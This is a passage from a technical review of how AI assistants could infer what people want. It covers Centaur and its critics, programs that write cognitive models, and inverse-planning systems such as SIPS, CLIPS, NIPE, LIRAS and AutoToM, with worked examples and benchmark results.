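Several critics doubt that Centaur predicts people for the right reasons. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) either removed the instructions from four experiments or replaced them with an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four. When they removed everything except the participant's past choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, although it did predict better with the original text.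 The order to answer J is a weaker test than it looks, because the rest of the transcript showed the participant ignoring that order, and a good predictor should predict that the participant will keep ignoring it.

Oh and Gobet found that their own models did use the situation. When they kept the layout of the transcripts but replaced what participants saw and what happened after each choice with generic placeholders, the models lost about three quarters of what they had gained from training and fell below chance. Past choices therefore can't account for all of the accuracy.

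Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur behaves like a person when it continues from its own choices. In one task, two slot machines pay out 80% and 20% of the time, and then the rates swap. People switch machines after several trials, but in some runs Centaur never did. A rule that repeats the last choice never switches either, even though it predicts most of a person's next choices correctly.

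The two teams disagree about whether Centaur explores as people do in another slot-machine task. Binz and colleagues found that its scores and exploration resembled people's when it continued from its own choices, while Namazova and colleagues found that it failed to explore more when it had more choices left. The teams used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

This weakness would matter more when an assistant plans ahead than when it computes a posterior. Computing a posterior only requires the probability of each action the person has already taken, but planning requires simulating what the person will do over many steps, and a model that drifts away from human behaviour will mislead the assistant.

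Other critics object that predicting choices does not explain them. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur does not specify any mechanisms of thought. They add that it could learn almost any pattern, including ones that no serious theory of the mind allows, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) report that other language models came close to Centaur's fit on one planning task when given only a description of the task. They argue that inferring human-like thinking from human-like behaviour is like supposing that an aeroplane flies the way a bird does.

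This objection matters for anyone who wants to use Centaur inside Bayes' rule, even though an assistant needs correct probabilities rather than a theory of the mind. A theory can be used to predict how people would behave if they wanted something else, but a summary of their past behaviour may not be enough to do so.

In a 2026 paper, Binz and colleagues partly answered their critics by reporting that Centaur improved on its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on new tasks, which is evidence that it did not only memorise its training experiments. Their original paper also describes how Centaur can help people find explanations of human choices, even though it provides none itself. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that four experts had rated. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings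 and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this strategy missed, in which people sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average, which produced an interpretable model that fitted the data about as well as Centaur.

### Models that people can read

Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) automated much of this work in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models Using Large Language Models*. In their system, GeCCo, a language model receives the task instructions, some participants' data and a template, then writes candidate theories of the behaviour as code. The resulting programs rivalled or beat the best models in the literature on decision-making, learning, planning and working memory. Unlike Centaur, they are short enough for a person to read and edit.

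Such a program can still fit well for a bad reason, such as using the outcome of a choice to predict the choice itself. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, a system that scrambles the later data and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change. DisCo also removes redundant parameters, since two parameters that have the same effect can't each measure a separate trait. On average, the surviving programs still fitted better than standard models on tasks of planning, learning and memory.

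Readable code would keep an explicit Bayesian model easy to inspect. But Kwon and colleagues define a model as a function from a person's history to the probability of their next choice, without the person's goal as an input.

### The missing goal

Centaur has the same gap. It estimates $P(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in context $s$, where the context includes the task and the person's past choices. Bayes' rule needs $P(a \mid s, g)$, which also depends on the goal $g$. The two are related by

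$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_g P(a \mid s, g)\, P(g \mid s).$$

A network trained only on choices learns the left-hand side, and many different combinations of goals and human models add up to the same total. Suppose that 60% of people who enter the kitchen step toward the kettle, and a network has learned this perfectly. At least three explanations fit:

| Share who want tea | $\beta$ | Probability that someone who steps toward the fridge wants tea |
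|---|---|---|
| 60% | Infinite (no mistakes) | 0 |
| 63% | 1 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 1 |

The network's predictions are equally good in all three cases, but an assistant that sees someone step toward the fridge needs to know which one is true. Watching each person for longer would help, since people in the first row never change direction. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine goals, so longer observation couldn't remove the ambiguity entirely. The gambling data have the same problem. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 55% chance of $10 may have misjudged the odds or just like certainty.

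Some of Centaur's training text does state a goal. In one task, the instructions tell participants to choose the slot machines that will give them the most points. But every participant got the same instructions, so the data don't show how people would have behaved with a different goal. This may be one reason Centaur could manage without instructions in Liu and Ding's tests.

A network trained on past choices can also miss evidence about goals. Suppose it has learned that people who take one step in a direction usually take another. After one step toward the kettle, it might give a second step a probability of 0.95 if the person wants tea and 0.90 if they want a snack. The second step then raises the posterior for tea only from 0.88 to 0.89, whereas the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ raises it to 0.98. The smaller update is right if people keep walking out of habit, but if they keep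 walking because they want tea, the network has treated goal-directed behavior as habit. A model based on either explanation can predict the second step well.

The most direct remedy is to record the behaviour of people whose goals the researchers know. Researchers can give people different goals in the same situation and train a network on what they do, with the goal included in the text. Laidlaw and colleagues trained human models by imitation in the video game Minecraft. However, assigned goals come from a list, and people may pursue them differently from their own. Researchers could instead ask people afterwards what they were trying to do, but people may misremember their reasons or make them sound neater than they were.

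It would take less work to ask an existing language model what a person who wants tea would do next, ask the same about a person who wants a snack, and use the answers as likelihoods. To test this, researchers would have to change only the goal and see whether the model's predictions shift as much as people's behaviour does. Liu and Ding changed the instructions that Centaur received, but the participants' goals stayed the same, so their experiment doesn't test this. The results on gambles suggest that models like GPT-4o would often exaggerate the shift, because they predict that people will pursue a goal more consistently than they actually do.

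Readable programs offer another route because an engineer can edit them directly. Many standard learning models have one line that updates each option's value from the points it has earned and another that turns those values into probabilities of choosing each option. An engineer could replace the points with a different reward without changing the rest. Only new data could show whether people with that goal would behave as the edited program predicts.

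### From key presses to long tasks

A session in Psych-101 can contain hundreds of choices, but most are small, such as pressing one of two keys. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on something closer to real work, using nine studies of people reading computer code. Participants did tasks such as predicting a piece of code's output or rating its readability. Centaur matched their answers more closely than Llama did, and its predictions improved more when it was given information about the task. This is encouraging because Centaur was trained on general psychology experiments. But Lehmen and colleagues had to exclude studies with long free-text answers, and people mostly communicate with assistants in free text.

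Long tasks also make small errors in the human model more serious. Suppose an error in the model adds 0.1 to the log odds of the wrong goal with each action, which is slightly less than Centaur's lead of 0.12 over the cognitive models. After $n$ actions, the error multiplies the odds of the wrong goal by $e^{0.1n}$, which is 2.7 after 10 actions, 148 after 50 and about 22,000 after 100. The posterior will still move toward the right goal if each action provides, on average, more than 0.1 of real evidence for it on the same scale. If actions provide less, the assistant will become more confident in the wrong goal the longer it watches.

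## Tests of inverse planners in simulated worlds

A better human model doesn't reduce the computation inverse planning requires, since the observer still has to plan for every goal it considers. Engineers have tried to reduce this computation in small simulated worlds, such as mazes and block-stacking puzzles. Because they know the true goal in these worlds, they can measure whether an inference is right, as well as whether it agrees with what human observers think.

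### Keeping a few weighted guesses

Sequential Monte Carlo approximates the full posterior with a limited set of weighted guesses. When new evidence arrives, the algorithm multiplies each guess's weight by the probability of that evidence under the guess. It occasionally resamples by drawing a new set of guesses from the old one according to their weights, so guesses with high weights tend to gain copies and those with low weights tend to disappear.

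Suppose that someone in the kitchen wants to make tea, get a snack or wash the dishes, and that the three goals are equally likely at first. At each step, the person moves toward the place for their goal with probability 0.8 and toward each of the other two places with probability 0.1. The algorithm draws six guesses about the goal at random and gets three for tea, two for a snack and one for the dishes. The person then steps toward the kettle.

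| | Tea | Snack | Washing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at the start | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of a step toward the kettle | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of the weight after the step | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Guesses after resampling | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The exact posterior for tea is 0.80. The algorithm's figure is too high because it started with too many guesses for tea. The last row shows one outcome of resampling, in which the only guess for washing up is dropped. The chance of that is about 80%.

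If the person now turns and takes two steps toward the sink, the exact posterior probability of washing up rises to 0.88. The algorithm still gives it zero, because none of the surviving guesses includes it. Using more guesses makes this failure rarer. Another remedy, called rejuvenation, is to propose changes to the guesses, such as swapping tea for washing up, and accept or reject each change by a rule that keeps the guesses representative of the posterior.

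### People who plan a little at a time

Boltzmann models usually assume that people know the value of every action but sometimes fail to choose the best one. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models people as planning a short way ahead, carrying out that plan, and planning again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. In this model, mistakes come from not planning far enough ahead.

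The simulated person explores possible future states one at a time and may give up after any of them. With the settings used in most of the tests, this works out at about 38 states per search on average. The probability of exploring state $s$ next, for someone with goal $g$, is

$$P(s) \propto e^{-f(s,g)/\gamma},$$

where $f$ is the cost of reaching the state plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost, and $\gamma$ controls how random the search is. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the person is about 22,000 times less likely to explore a state that looks one step worse than another. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the factor is only about 7.

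The inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), uses the same assumption to reduce computation. Each guess contains a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. While the plan covers the person's next action, SIPS only checks whether that action matches the plan. It calls the planner again only for guesses whose plans have run out or no longer fit the situation.

An observer that planned from scratch for 200 goals at each of 50 steps would need 10,000 planner calls. If each partial plan lasted five steps, one guess per goal would need only 2,000. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used ten guesses per goal in their main tests, which would bring the total to 20,000. Most of the saving therefore has to come from shorter calls, which are possible because the observer, like the simulated person, never has to solve the whole problem for any goal.

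This human model also works better when people fail. In one of the paper's puzzles, a player wants a blue gem behind two locked doors and has to collect two keys at the bottom of the maze first. The player instead uses the only key in hand on the nearer door and gets stuck. An observer who assumes that people know the value of every action would take this as evidence that the player doesn't want the blue gem, since the move puts it out of reach. SIPS allows that a short-sighted player who wanted the blue gem might make this move, and it infers the right goal.

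### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four worlds. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger to one of three places. In Doors, Keys & Gems, a player wants one of three gems. In Block Words, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker's goal is one of 20 possible sets of attacks on up to ten servers, and this world has about $10^{30}$ states.

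The experiments compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, both using the Boltzmann formula. One estimated the value of each action by sampling states at random. The other had an unfair advantage because it had advance access to the states the person would visit and could concentrate on those. The accuracy columns show how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions.

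| World | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance knowledge | SIPS, seconds per action | Boltzmann, seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block Words | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Intrusion Detection | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 28.0 | 1,069 |

The ordinary Boltzmann method did no better than chance in two of the worlds because it hadn't computed accurate action values even after 250,000 updates. That failure was computational, so we can conclude little from it about the Boltzmann assumption. The version with advance knowledge was more accurate than SIPS in all four worlds by the end. The table is therefore good evidence that SIPS makes inference practical in large worlds, but not that its human model picks the right goal more often when computation is unlimited.

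SIPS did better earlier in a task. After a quarter of the actions in Doors, Keys & Gems, it ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann method with advance knowledge. It also led at that point in Taxi and Block Words, but not in Intrusion Detection. Early inferences matter because an assistant has less left to help with once a task is nearly finished.

The paths in these tests came from simulated players. Some were optimal, and the others came from the same human model that SIPS assumes, with the same settings. To see how much this helped, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried other kinds of players in two of the worlds:

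| Who produced the actions | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated players that match SIPS's assumptions | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Players who give up searching much sooner | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Boltzmann players | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Optimal players | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |

In Block Words, accuracy fell to 0.43 for simulated players who judged progress only by how many parts of the goal were in place. The results for real people are encouraging, but they come from a pilot with five participants, 30 runs each, and at most five possible goals. Even so, SIPS was wrong about a quarter of the time when most of the evidence was available.

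Another pilot compared SIPS with human observers. Eight people watched ten paths in Doors, Keys & Gems, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged the player's goal as each path unfolded. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann method with advance knowledge. Backtracking was one reason for the difference. When a player turned round to fetch a second key, people and SIPS changed their guess to a different gem. The Boltzmann method kept its earlier guess because it treats undoing a move as a fairly likely mistake.

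*Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (Zhi-Xuan, 2025), an MIT thesis, reports that SIPS now runs faster than real time, handles hundreds of possible goals and remains robust to human mistakes. Zhi-Xuan's research statement, written under the name Tan, says SIPS processes 10 to 75 actions per second on one processor and is 100 to 1,000 times faster than inverse reinforcement learning. In the average times from 2020, SIPS was about 180 times faster in Doors, Keys & Gems, 38 times faster in Intrusion Detection and 15 times faster in Block Words, but 16 times slower in Taxi. The higher range in the research statement may reflect later software, or the time each method needs before the first action, which differed by a factor of about 1,000 in Doors, Keys & Gems.

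### Letting cues propose the goals

The 2020 version of SIPS avoids full planning, but it still needs guesses for every goal on the list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledged this limit, noting that the goals people pursue are "easily infinite". With $G$ goals, $T$ actions and a planner that takes up to $B$ search steps per action, exact inference takes about $G \times B \times T$ search steps. If the goals are 807 possible words, the budget is 100 steps per action and there are 12 actions, the total is nearly a million.

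The word-guessing model in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* avoids this problem by using cues to suggest goals. For example, a boiling kettle makes people think of tea before they have considered every reason for boiling water. In the paper's model, the cues come from a small model of English spelling, which completes partly built words in about the same time regardless of vocabulary size.

After every action, the algorithm draws a few new words from the spelling model and uses inverse planning to check how well each explains the person's actions so far. It updates the weights of its earlier guesses, resamples all the guesses down to a fixed number, and merges duplicates. To keep the spelling model from biasing the result, the algorithm divides each new guess's weight by the probability of drawing that word from the model. If two words are equally plausible but one is drawn ten times as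 often, each draw of the other gets ten times the weight.

The planning check matters because cues can mislead. Suppose someone stacks *i* on *n* on *k*, which suggests *pink*, and then puts a *t* on top of the *p*. The spelling model still suggests *pink*, since *ink* is still there to complete, but a person spelling *pink* would have no reason to cover the *p*. In this version of SIPS, the final action choice follows the Boltzmann formula, so with $\beta = 1$, a move that adds two steps to the shortest route is 0.14 times as likely as the best move.

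The researchers tested the method on 100 people, each of whom watched 8 of 16 block-stacking scenes and typed in the words they thought someone might be spelling. Any English word of three to eight letters was allowed if the blocks could spell it, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities per scene. A correct guess earned ten cents divided by the number of words on the person's list, so it paid to keep the list short. On a laptop, the methods compared as follows:

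| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability of the true word | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over all words | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Cues and planning, 2 guesses | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Cues and planning, 20 guesses | 0.44 | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| Cues alone, 20 guesses | 0.001 | 0.147 | 0.052 |

The approximation may score slightly higher than exact inference partly because this measure rewards overconfidence. If the evidence supports two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a calibrated observer gives the true word a probability of 0.52 on average, while an observer that always puts all its probability on the likelier word gives it 0.60. An assistant that uses its posterior to decide when to ask a question needs calibrated probabilities, so the method's small lead may not be a real advantage.

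The variation between runs, shown in the last column, also matters because a real assistant makes each inference only once. With two guesses, the standard deviation was larger than the average, so a single run could easily miss the true word or be far too sure of it. Twenty guesses cut the variation by about two thirds and still took less than half a second. A more thorough planner raised the average probability to 0.204 with 20 guesses, but took 2.14 seconds per action.

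The two-guess version is still weak at inferring unusual goals. In one scene the word was *chump*, but the early moves suggested *jump* and *hump*. Exact inference gave *chump* a substantial probability by the tenth action. The two-guess version mostly missed it until the twelfth and final action, as did most of the participants. An assistant with the same weakness would do worst for users who want something unusual, and it might fail to ask them when it should.

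The combined method matched human judgement better than either of its parts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap with people's guesses was 0.35 for cues and planning with two guesses, 0.31 for exact inference, and at most 0.32 for cues alone. The guesses of two random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44, so the best model still missed part of what people have in common. People were also slower than the model to give up a misleading first guess.

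The speed depends on a good source of suggestions. When the researchers replaced their spelling cue with a cruder one that completed any stack of letters on the table, the average probability of the true word fell from 0.153 to 0.115 with two guesses. (The 0.153 comes from separate runs with the same settings as in the table.) Even the better cue works only for spelling. The grant proposal *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence* (Zhi Xuan, 2025) lists two future milestones: a version that works across domains, and an efficient way to plan helpful actions while uncertain about the user's goals.

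Without such a cue, a planner that can handle hundreds of goals is still far from handling the million that twenty yes-or-no preferences produce. At the speed in the table, exact inference over a million goals would take at least two and a half hours per action.

### Tools that cut the engineering work

Building an inverse planner used to require writing a planner, a human model and an inference algorithm for each new problem. SIPS avoids much of this work by using Gen, a system for probabilistic programs. The programmer writes the human model and decides how the algorithm should propose and revise its guesses. Gen then works out the weights and the acceptance rule for rejuvenation, which are easy to get wrong by hand. Tan also wrote a companion library of standard sequential Monte Carlo steps that programmers can combine.

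The worlds are written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a situation as a list of facts and each action by its conditions and effects. For example, a person can stack block A on block B if they are holding A and nothing is on top of B. Afterwards, A is on B and the person's hand is empty. The same model of a human can run in any world described this way, which is how SIPS could move from mazes to network attacks.

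*A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more specialised language called memo. Its basic commands include "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses", and programmers can nest them to describe one person reasoning about another. Models written in memo are shorter than their equivalents in older languages. They also run much faster, because memo turns them into operations on large arrays of numbers, which modern hardware handles well.

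The probabilistic language memo also catches a common type of mistake. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Zoe, who wants to meet Ali at a bar but doesn't know which one he will choose. Suppose there are two bars, Ali is equally likely to pick either, and meeting him has a utility of 10 for Zoe. Whichever bar she picks, she has a 50% chance of meeting him. But a natural-looking program in WebPPL, an older language, multiplies the probability of every outcome in which they meet by $e^{10}$, which puts their chance of meeting above 99.99%. The program in effect lets Zoe's wishes control where Ali goes. memo keeps track of who chooses and who knows each thing, and won't run a program like this.

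The same mistake could lead an assistant to assume that users know things only the assistant has seen, such as that a file has moved. memo would catch some of these errors before the program ran. It wouldn't catch a false assumption about what users want, since a coherent program can still be wrong about people.

Chandra and colleagues also show how to keep a model of the mind separate from knowledge about the world. They rebuilt the food-truck model with the map and the effects of each step in ordinary Python code, and used memo for what the student knows, wants and chooses. They then combined memo with a model of physics, using a scene from a well-known experiment with infants. Someone jumps on the way to an object, and a screen hides the ground beneath the jump. Observers tend to infer a barrier behind the screen, because jumping takes effort and solid objects block the way. This inference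 requires both psychology and physics. An assistant could be divided similarly, with one model of users and a separate model of each piece of software they work with.

### Who describes the world

In all these systems, a person had decided what exists, what actions are possible and what each action does. The survey *AI Planning* (2024) describes this as the field's traditional arrangement, in which the engineer recognises the structure of the world and the planner uses it. In most of the tests, the engineer also supplied the goals. The word-guessing experiment relaxed this, but "spell an English word" still precisely describes every goal a person could have in it.

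A real assistant would have to build such a description itself, often in the middle of a task. Someone who asks for help with a quarterly report is working with files, colleagues, deadlines and unspoken rules about what the finance director will accept, and nobody has written these down as facts and actions. Geffner (2026), in *Representation learning to act and plan*, treats learning what actions do as one of the central research problems in planning. Zhi Xuan's proposal includes a new language for describing websites in enough detail for planning and inverse planning, followed by an assistant that runs in a web browser.

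Errors in the description would affect the inferred goal as well as the plan. Suppose a user saves a spreadsheet in an old file format because a client's software can't open the new one. If the assistant's model doesn't include the client's software, the step looks pointless under the true goal, and a goal such as "archive this file" may explain it better. Skalse and Abate's slippery floor example shows the same problem in theory, and a faster algorithm wouldn't fix it. If the model has no action that matches what the user did, that behaviour has zero probability under every goal, and Bayes' rule can't be applied unless the designer has allowed for unexplained actions.

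Current language models write code well and encode a lot of knowledge about file formats and finance directors, so they could plausibly draft the symbolic description, suggest the goals and estimate what a user would say in pursuit of each one. CLIPS, the successor to SIPS, already uses a language model for the last of these tasks.

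## Benchmarks of hybrids that put language models inside Bayesian inference

In a hybrid, a neural network supplies parts of an explicit Bayesian model of intent, such as the description of the situation, the list of goals or the likelihood, while the program still updates a probability for each goal. Hybrids differ mainly in how much the network does. LaBToM, described earlier, uses a language model only to translate sentences, whereas a system called AutoToM uses one to choose the variables, propose their possible values and estimate every probability. Giving the network more to do saves engineering work but makes the posterior depend more on unchecked estimates.

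### Scoring an instruction

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLIPS, which interprets ambiguous requests by combining a person's words with their actions so far. For example, someone in a maze with three red keys might ask, "Can you pass me the red key?"

CLIPS assumes that the person makes a plan for both parties and may say part of it aloud. For each possible goal, it works out such a joint plan, using the Boltzmann formula to allow for mistakes. It then simulates the next few steps, keeps the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key, and picks a few of them at random to form a command in a formal language. A language model that has seen some examples of commands paired with sentences supplies the probability of the person's actual words $u$ given each command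 $c$. The likelihood of the words under a plan $\pi$ is

$$P(u \mid \pi) = \sum_c P(u \mid c)\, P(c \mid \pi).$$

Suppose the person in the kitchen asks for a spoon. Someone making tea is equally likely to ask for a spoon, a cup or the milk, and someone making a snack is equally likely to ask for a spoon or a bowl. If the language model gives the sentence a probability of 0.01 when the command is to hand over a spoon, and almost zero otherwise, the likelihood of the sentence is 0.01/3 ≈ 0.0033 for tea and 0.01/2 = 0.005 for a snack. The words alone lower the probability of tea from 0.50 to 0.40. If the person has also stepped toward the kettle, the probability of tea is 0.83 with $\beta = 1$.

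One of the obstacles to using language as evidence is having to sum over everything else the person could have said. CLIPS avoids this because a language model computes a sentence's probability word by word. CLIPS does still have to sum over possible commands, and there are 175 of them if a plan contains ten actions worth mentioning and an instruction can include up to three.

If an assistant has stood still so far and treats its inaction as part of the person's joint plan, it will infer that the person wants something that requires no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier systems made this mistake. CLIPS avoids it by updating only on what the person says and does.

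CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost under its posterior. In one puzzle, the person asks CLIPS to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want. However, its planning method assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so it assigns no value to gathering information. CLIPS can't ask questions, although deciding when to ask is one of the main reasons for having a posterior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave this to future work.

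They tested CLIPS on 30 maze puzzles with four possible gems and collected judgements from 100 people, with 50 ratings per puzzle. They also tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

| Method | Probability given to the true gem | Share of chosen help that was right | Share of the right help chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| CLIPS with instructions only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
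| CLIPS with actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Some puzzles have no certain answer, so no method could score 1 in the first column. Guessing would score 0.25, so GPT-4V inferred almost nothing about the person's goal. Its judgements correlated with people's at only 0.10, compared with 0.93 for CLIPS.

The second test used VirtualHome, a simulated household, with 25 problems and 6 to 12 possible tasks. In one problem, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that they need three of each. CLIPS gave the true task a probability of 0.63, against 0.37 with instructions only and 0.25 with actions only. This test included neither GPT-4V nor human raters.

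The strongest result is that words and actions together are much better evidence of intent than either alone. The comparison with GPT-4V is weaker, because CLIPS received an exact symbolic description of each maze, while GPT-4V had to read a single picture and the researchers took only one answer from it per puzzle. CLIPS was also helping a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes.

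CLIPS used language models that were small and old even in 2024, including OpenAI's curie, which has 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers chose base models because their probabilities are more spread out. Consistent with this choice, Binz and colleagues later found that further training makes models worse at predicting people.

### Translating a scene into code

CLIPS still needs an engineer to describe the world. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model instead. Given a story about a game show in which Alice is trying to reach one of three trophies, GPT-3.5 translates the layout, the rules and Alice's actions into code. An ordinary inverse planner then calculates the posterior over which trophy she wants.

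In one story, a gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, a silver one is 3 steps south and a bronze one is 5 steps south. NIPE's prior makes each trophy's probability inversely proportional to its distance from her, so silver starts at 0.32 and bronze at 0.19. Alice then walks 4 steps south. Her first three steps fit silver and bronze equally well, but the fourth takes her past the silver trophy. NIPE and the human participants inferred that she wanted bronze. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated silver as more likely.

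Across 18 stories, NIPE's answers had a correlation of 0.93 with people's. The correlation was 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5, the model NIPE used as its translator. The gap was largest when the rules were strange, as in one set of stories where a key opened only doors of a different colour. On those stories, GPT-4's correlation with people fell to nearly zero and GPT-3.5's was negative, apparently because GPT-3.5 answered as if the colours should match. GPT-3.5 could translate this rule into code but couldn't reason with it reliably.

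However, NIPE's prompts contained two or three stories from the same game, which the researchers had translated by hand, and the program discarded any translation that wouldn't run. The unaided models' prompts contained no examples and no instruction to reason step by step.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a later system that handles pictures as well as text and uses the same prompt for several kinds of task. LIRAS uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a relatively small model from Google, to write the rules of the world in the planning language PDDL, list the goals, beliefs and costs the person might have, and identify what is in each square of each picture. An extended version of SIPS then does the inference.

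The researchers compared LIRAS with Gemini alone and with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They also tested a version of LIRAS in which Gemini wrote the same symbolic description but then answered the question itself. The table shows each method's correlation with people's judgements.

| Task | LIRAS | Gemini alone | Gemini with its own description | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
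| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Keys: standard rules | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Keys: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Keys: reusable | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Keys: colours must differ | 0.74 | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Keys: two players | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

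In the third column of scores, Gemini had the same description of the scene as the Bayesian engine but averaged only 0.24 across the nine rows, against 0.77 for LIRAS. This is good evidence that the engine itself improved the inferences and that translating the scene into code wasn't enough on its own.

The comparison with o3 is much closer. o3 averaged 0.63 and had the highest score in three rows, although those leads are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Its lowest scores were for the value of the astronaut's packages and for desires in the food-truck scenes. Among the puzzles with keys, it did worst when the keys were reusable. In one such puzzle, the player walks toward a key that could open the way to either gem A or gem B. People and LIRAS rated the two gems about equally likely to be the goal, while the unaided models favoured only B.

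LIRAS also came fairly close to the food-truck model that Baker and colleagues built by hand, which scored 0.78 for beliefs and 0.91 for desires on a slightly smaller set of scenes. Writing the model automatically therefore reduced accuracy somewhat for desires but not for beliefs.

The scenes were still convenient grids, which LIRAS examined square by square. That method wouldn't work for a photograph or a cluttered computer screen. Ying and colleagues added a list of possible actions to the instructions, and they note that rules such as "people can't walk through buildings" have to be stated explicitly. They also had LIRAS rewrite its code until the whole program ran. A program can run and still misdescribe the situation, so this check wouldn't help the assistant that doesn't know about a client's old software.

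### Letting the network build the whole model

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used a language model for nearly everything in *AutoToM*. Given a story and a question about someone's mind, GPT-4o lists what happened at each step and chooses the hidden variables that seem necessary. It then proposes a few possible values for each variable, such as "Mark thinks the salmon is in the microwave", and estimates the probabilities that link them. AutoToM discards the least likely values and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

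AutoToM starts with a small model of the last step only and expands it if the answer is too uncertain. It scores a model $M$ on a question $q$ by

$$U(M,q) = -H(q) - \alpha |M|,$$

where $|M|$ is the number of hidden variables, $\alpha$ is 0.02, and $H(q)$ is the entropy of the posterior over answers. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 if one answer is certain and 0.693 if two answers are equally likely. If the score is below −0.693, AutoToM tries adding a goal, a belief or an observation, and if that doesn't help enough, it includes an earlier step.

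In one story, Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. Does she believe that they are fresh? AutoToM's first model includes what she observed and believed but not what she did. It gives each answer a probability of 0.50, for a score of −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733. AutoToM then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and her action of using these roses. The probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97 and the score to −0.195, so AutoToM stops and correctly answers that she does.

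However, the score rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. If the expanded model had given a probability of 0.97 to Kavya knowing about the damage, its score would also have been −0.195. A model of the same size that gave the right answer a probability of 0.60 would have lost, with a score of about −0.733. Bayesian models are usually compared by how probable each one makes the observed behaviour, as Baker and colleagues did when they compared types of goal, but AutoToM's score doesn't include that probability.

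The threshold is also fairly low. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, AutoToM accepts any posterior that gives one answer a probability of at least 0.67. That may be sensible for a multiple-choice test, where it has to choose an answer, but an assistant about to delete a file should keep looking for evidence at that level of confidence.

Zhang and colleagues ran AutoToM on five benchmarks, with GPT-4o both as its component and as the unaided comparison:

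| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | Model calls per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Beliefs about where objects are | 77.0% | 88.3% | 32 | 9,800 |
| BigToM | Beliefs and actions in everyday stories | 82.4% | 86.9% | 14 | 6,500 |
| MMToM-QA | Beliefs and goals of someone searching a home | 44.0% | 75.5% | 31 | 14,400 |
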